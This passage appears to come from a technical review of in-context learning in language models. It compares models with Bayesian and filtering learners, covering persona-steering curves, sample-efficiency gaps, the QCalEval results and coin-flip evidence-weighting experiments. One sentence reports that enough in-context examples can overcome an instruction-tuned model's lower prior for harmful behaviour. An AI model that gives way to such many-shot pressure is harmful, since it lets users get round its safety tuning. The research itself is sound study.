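where $N$ is the number of examples and $\mu$ the strength of steering. The constant $b$ is the prior log-odds, $a$ and $g$ set the effects of steering and examples, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the value of further examples declines.

With $b = -6$, $g = 1.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering, the probability of the persona is 5% after four examples, 50% after 16 and 95% after 36. Steering that adds 3 to the log-odds moves the 50% point from 16 examples down to 4, and steering that subtracts 3 moves it up to 36. A small change in steering can therefore greatly change the number of examples needed.

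For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for held-out steering strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, averaged over five personas. Its predictions of the halfway point had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed values. Bigelow and colleagues fitted these curves to averages over many prompts and note that the formula describes averages better than individual responses.

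A static Bayesian learner with independent examples would have $\alpha = 0$, because each example would add the same amount to the log-odds on average. A positive $\alpha$ matches neither this learner nor the discounted filter, whose total levels off. If each new example is worth one unit, then after 128 examples the static learner has 128 units, the formula with $\alpha = 0.5$ has 11, and a filter with $\gamma = 0.95$ has 20. After 1,000 examples, the formula has 32 and is still growing, while the filter remains at 20. With text, it may also be reasonable for later examples to add less, because examples of one persona reveal overlapping information.

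In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, all the examples support the same persona, and Arora and colleagues' formula treats all examples as identical. The fits therefore measure the examples' total effect, but not how much each one contributes. If the curve flattens, the late examples may have added little, or the early ones may have lost influence. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by mixing examples of two personas and moving those of the less frequent persona from the start of the prompt to the end.

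The studies also attribute the effects of instruction tuning to different parameters. Zhang and colleagues found stronger discounting in instruction-tuned models. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the tuned version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, which enough examples could still overcome. Each study's model of learning can represent the change only through the parameters it includes, so neither result rules out the other.

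### A gap that stops closing

Researchers can use synthetic data to compare a transformer with the best possible learner. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers on curves built from sines and cosines, with up to ten frequencies and varying amounts of noise. The best possible learner for this task is Bayesian model averaging, which fits a ridge regression for each possible number of frequencies and weights the fits by their posterior probabilities. Joo and Klabjan measured how many examples the transformer and Bayesian model averaging each needed to reach the same accuracy.

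The transformer needed at most 1.1 times as many examples as the ideal method to reach modest targets, which took it about 19 examples on average. It needed about 1.45 times as many to reach the strictest targets. Its error kept falling with more examples, but the squared difference between its predictions and the ideal method's stopped shrinking after a few examples.

A constant gap is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the ideal method's error is $1/n$ and the transformer's is $1/n + 0.002$, where $n$ is the number of examples. To reach an error of 0.05, the ideal method needs 20 examples and the transformer needs 21. To reach 0.01 they need 100 and 125, and to reach 0.004 they need 250 and 500. The transformer can never reach an error of 0.002.

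Joo and Klabjan prove that, under broad conditions, the number of extra examples must grow, and they call the inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning. But their proof assumes that the gap stays above some positive level, so it does not explain why the gap plateaus. In their experiments, larger models and longer training prompts made the gap smaller but did not change its shape.

Forgetting would create a plateau on a fixed task, and so would any approximation error that doesn't shrink with more data. Joo and Klabjan compare the plateau to that of a simple average of all the ridge regressions, which never learns how many frequencies the curve has. Each regression gives old and new examples equal weight, so forgetting can't be the cause of the average's plateau. Reordering the examples would help decide between the explanations, because only a model that forgets should consistently favour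 the latest examples. Fu and colleagues' transformers, trained on a similar task, retained early examples well.

Some recent models do worse when given more than one example. *QCalEval* (2026) tested 17 vision-language models on plots from quantum computer calibration, with zero to five labelled example plots in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 44.4 to 84.7, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4's rose from 49.2 to 81.5. All five Qwen3.5 models did best with one example and then declined. The largest of them, with 397 billion parameters, had the lowest peak score, 34.9.

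None of the three curves above includes this decline. On a fixed task with the right model of the data, even a filter that forgets gets more accurate on average with each example until its error reaches a floor. The decline could occur because the models have trouble handling several images and labels at once, although *QCalEval* found that the number of images alone did not explain it. Either way, a filter's equations do not describe how these models learn on this task.

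### Error and uncertainty can come apart

Even a perfect $1/n$ curve would not show that a model's uncertainty about the task had shrunk. A program that averaged all its readings would have nearly the same error curve as a static Kalman filter with a broad prior, without tracking any variance.

Log loss depends on the whole forecast, but it is a weak test of whether a forecaster reduces its stated uncertainty as its estimate improves. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the squared error of the estimate falls from 0.3 to 0. A calibrated forecaster narrows its predictive variance from 1.3 to 1, and its average loss falls by 0.131 nats. If a forecaster keeps its predictive variance at 1.3, its loss still falls by 0.115 nats, almost nine tenths as much, because its estimate is better.

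Two equal forecasts can rest on different amounts of evidence, and new evidence can reveal the difference. With a uniform prior, one head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a forecast of 0.5. Another head raises the first forecast to 0.60 and the second to only 0.51. Li and colleagues applied this test to six models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They chose cases where a record of 64 flips and a summary of 64 flips led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen new flips to both. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. In Qwen3-32B, the two estimates moved by similar amounts.

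Nine open models with up to 397 billion parameters counted 64 flips as the equivalent of 20 to 53 flips when the prompt gave a record, and 9 to 151 when it gave a summary, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models re-read the prompt each time they produce an answer, rather than storing how much evidence they have seen. To test this in Llama-3.1-8B, they hid the first 48 flips of a 64-flip record from the positions after the record. The last 16 flips remained visible, and the model had computed their activations with the whole record visible. If those activations contained a filter's running posterior, hiding the older flips should have made little difference. Instead, the record kept only 34% of its effect on the forecast and 29% of its worth in flips.

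They also copied the activations at the end of a long record into a short one. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record was still worth only about 2 flips after the copy, compared with 21 for the long one. This is more direct evidence than any learning curve that the model doesn't keep a running covariance, although another part of the network might hold information that they didn't copy.

When models reasoned in writing before answering, they again gave the old evidence close to its full weight. Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. They then gave 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67, whether the flips came as a record or as a summary. Among the newest commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight close to 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73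 times the weight it gave a record. Li and colleagues could see only these commercial models' replies and could not switch off reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5, so the correct weights may come from explicit counting.
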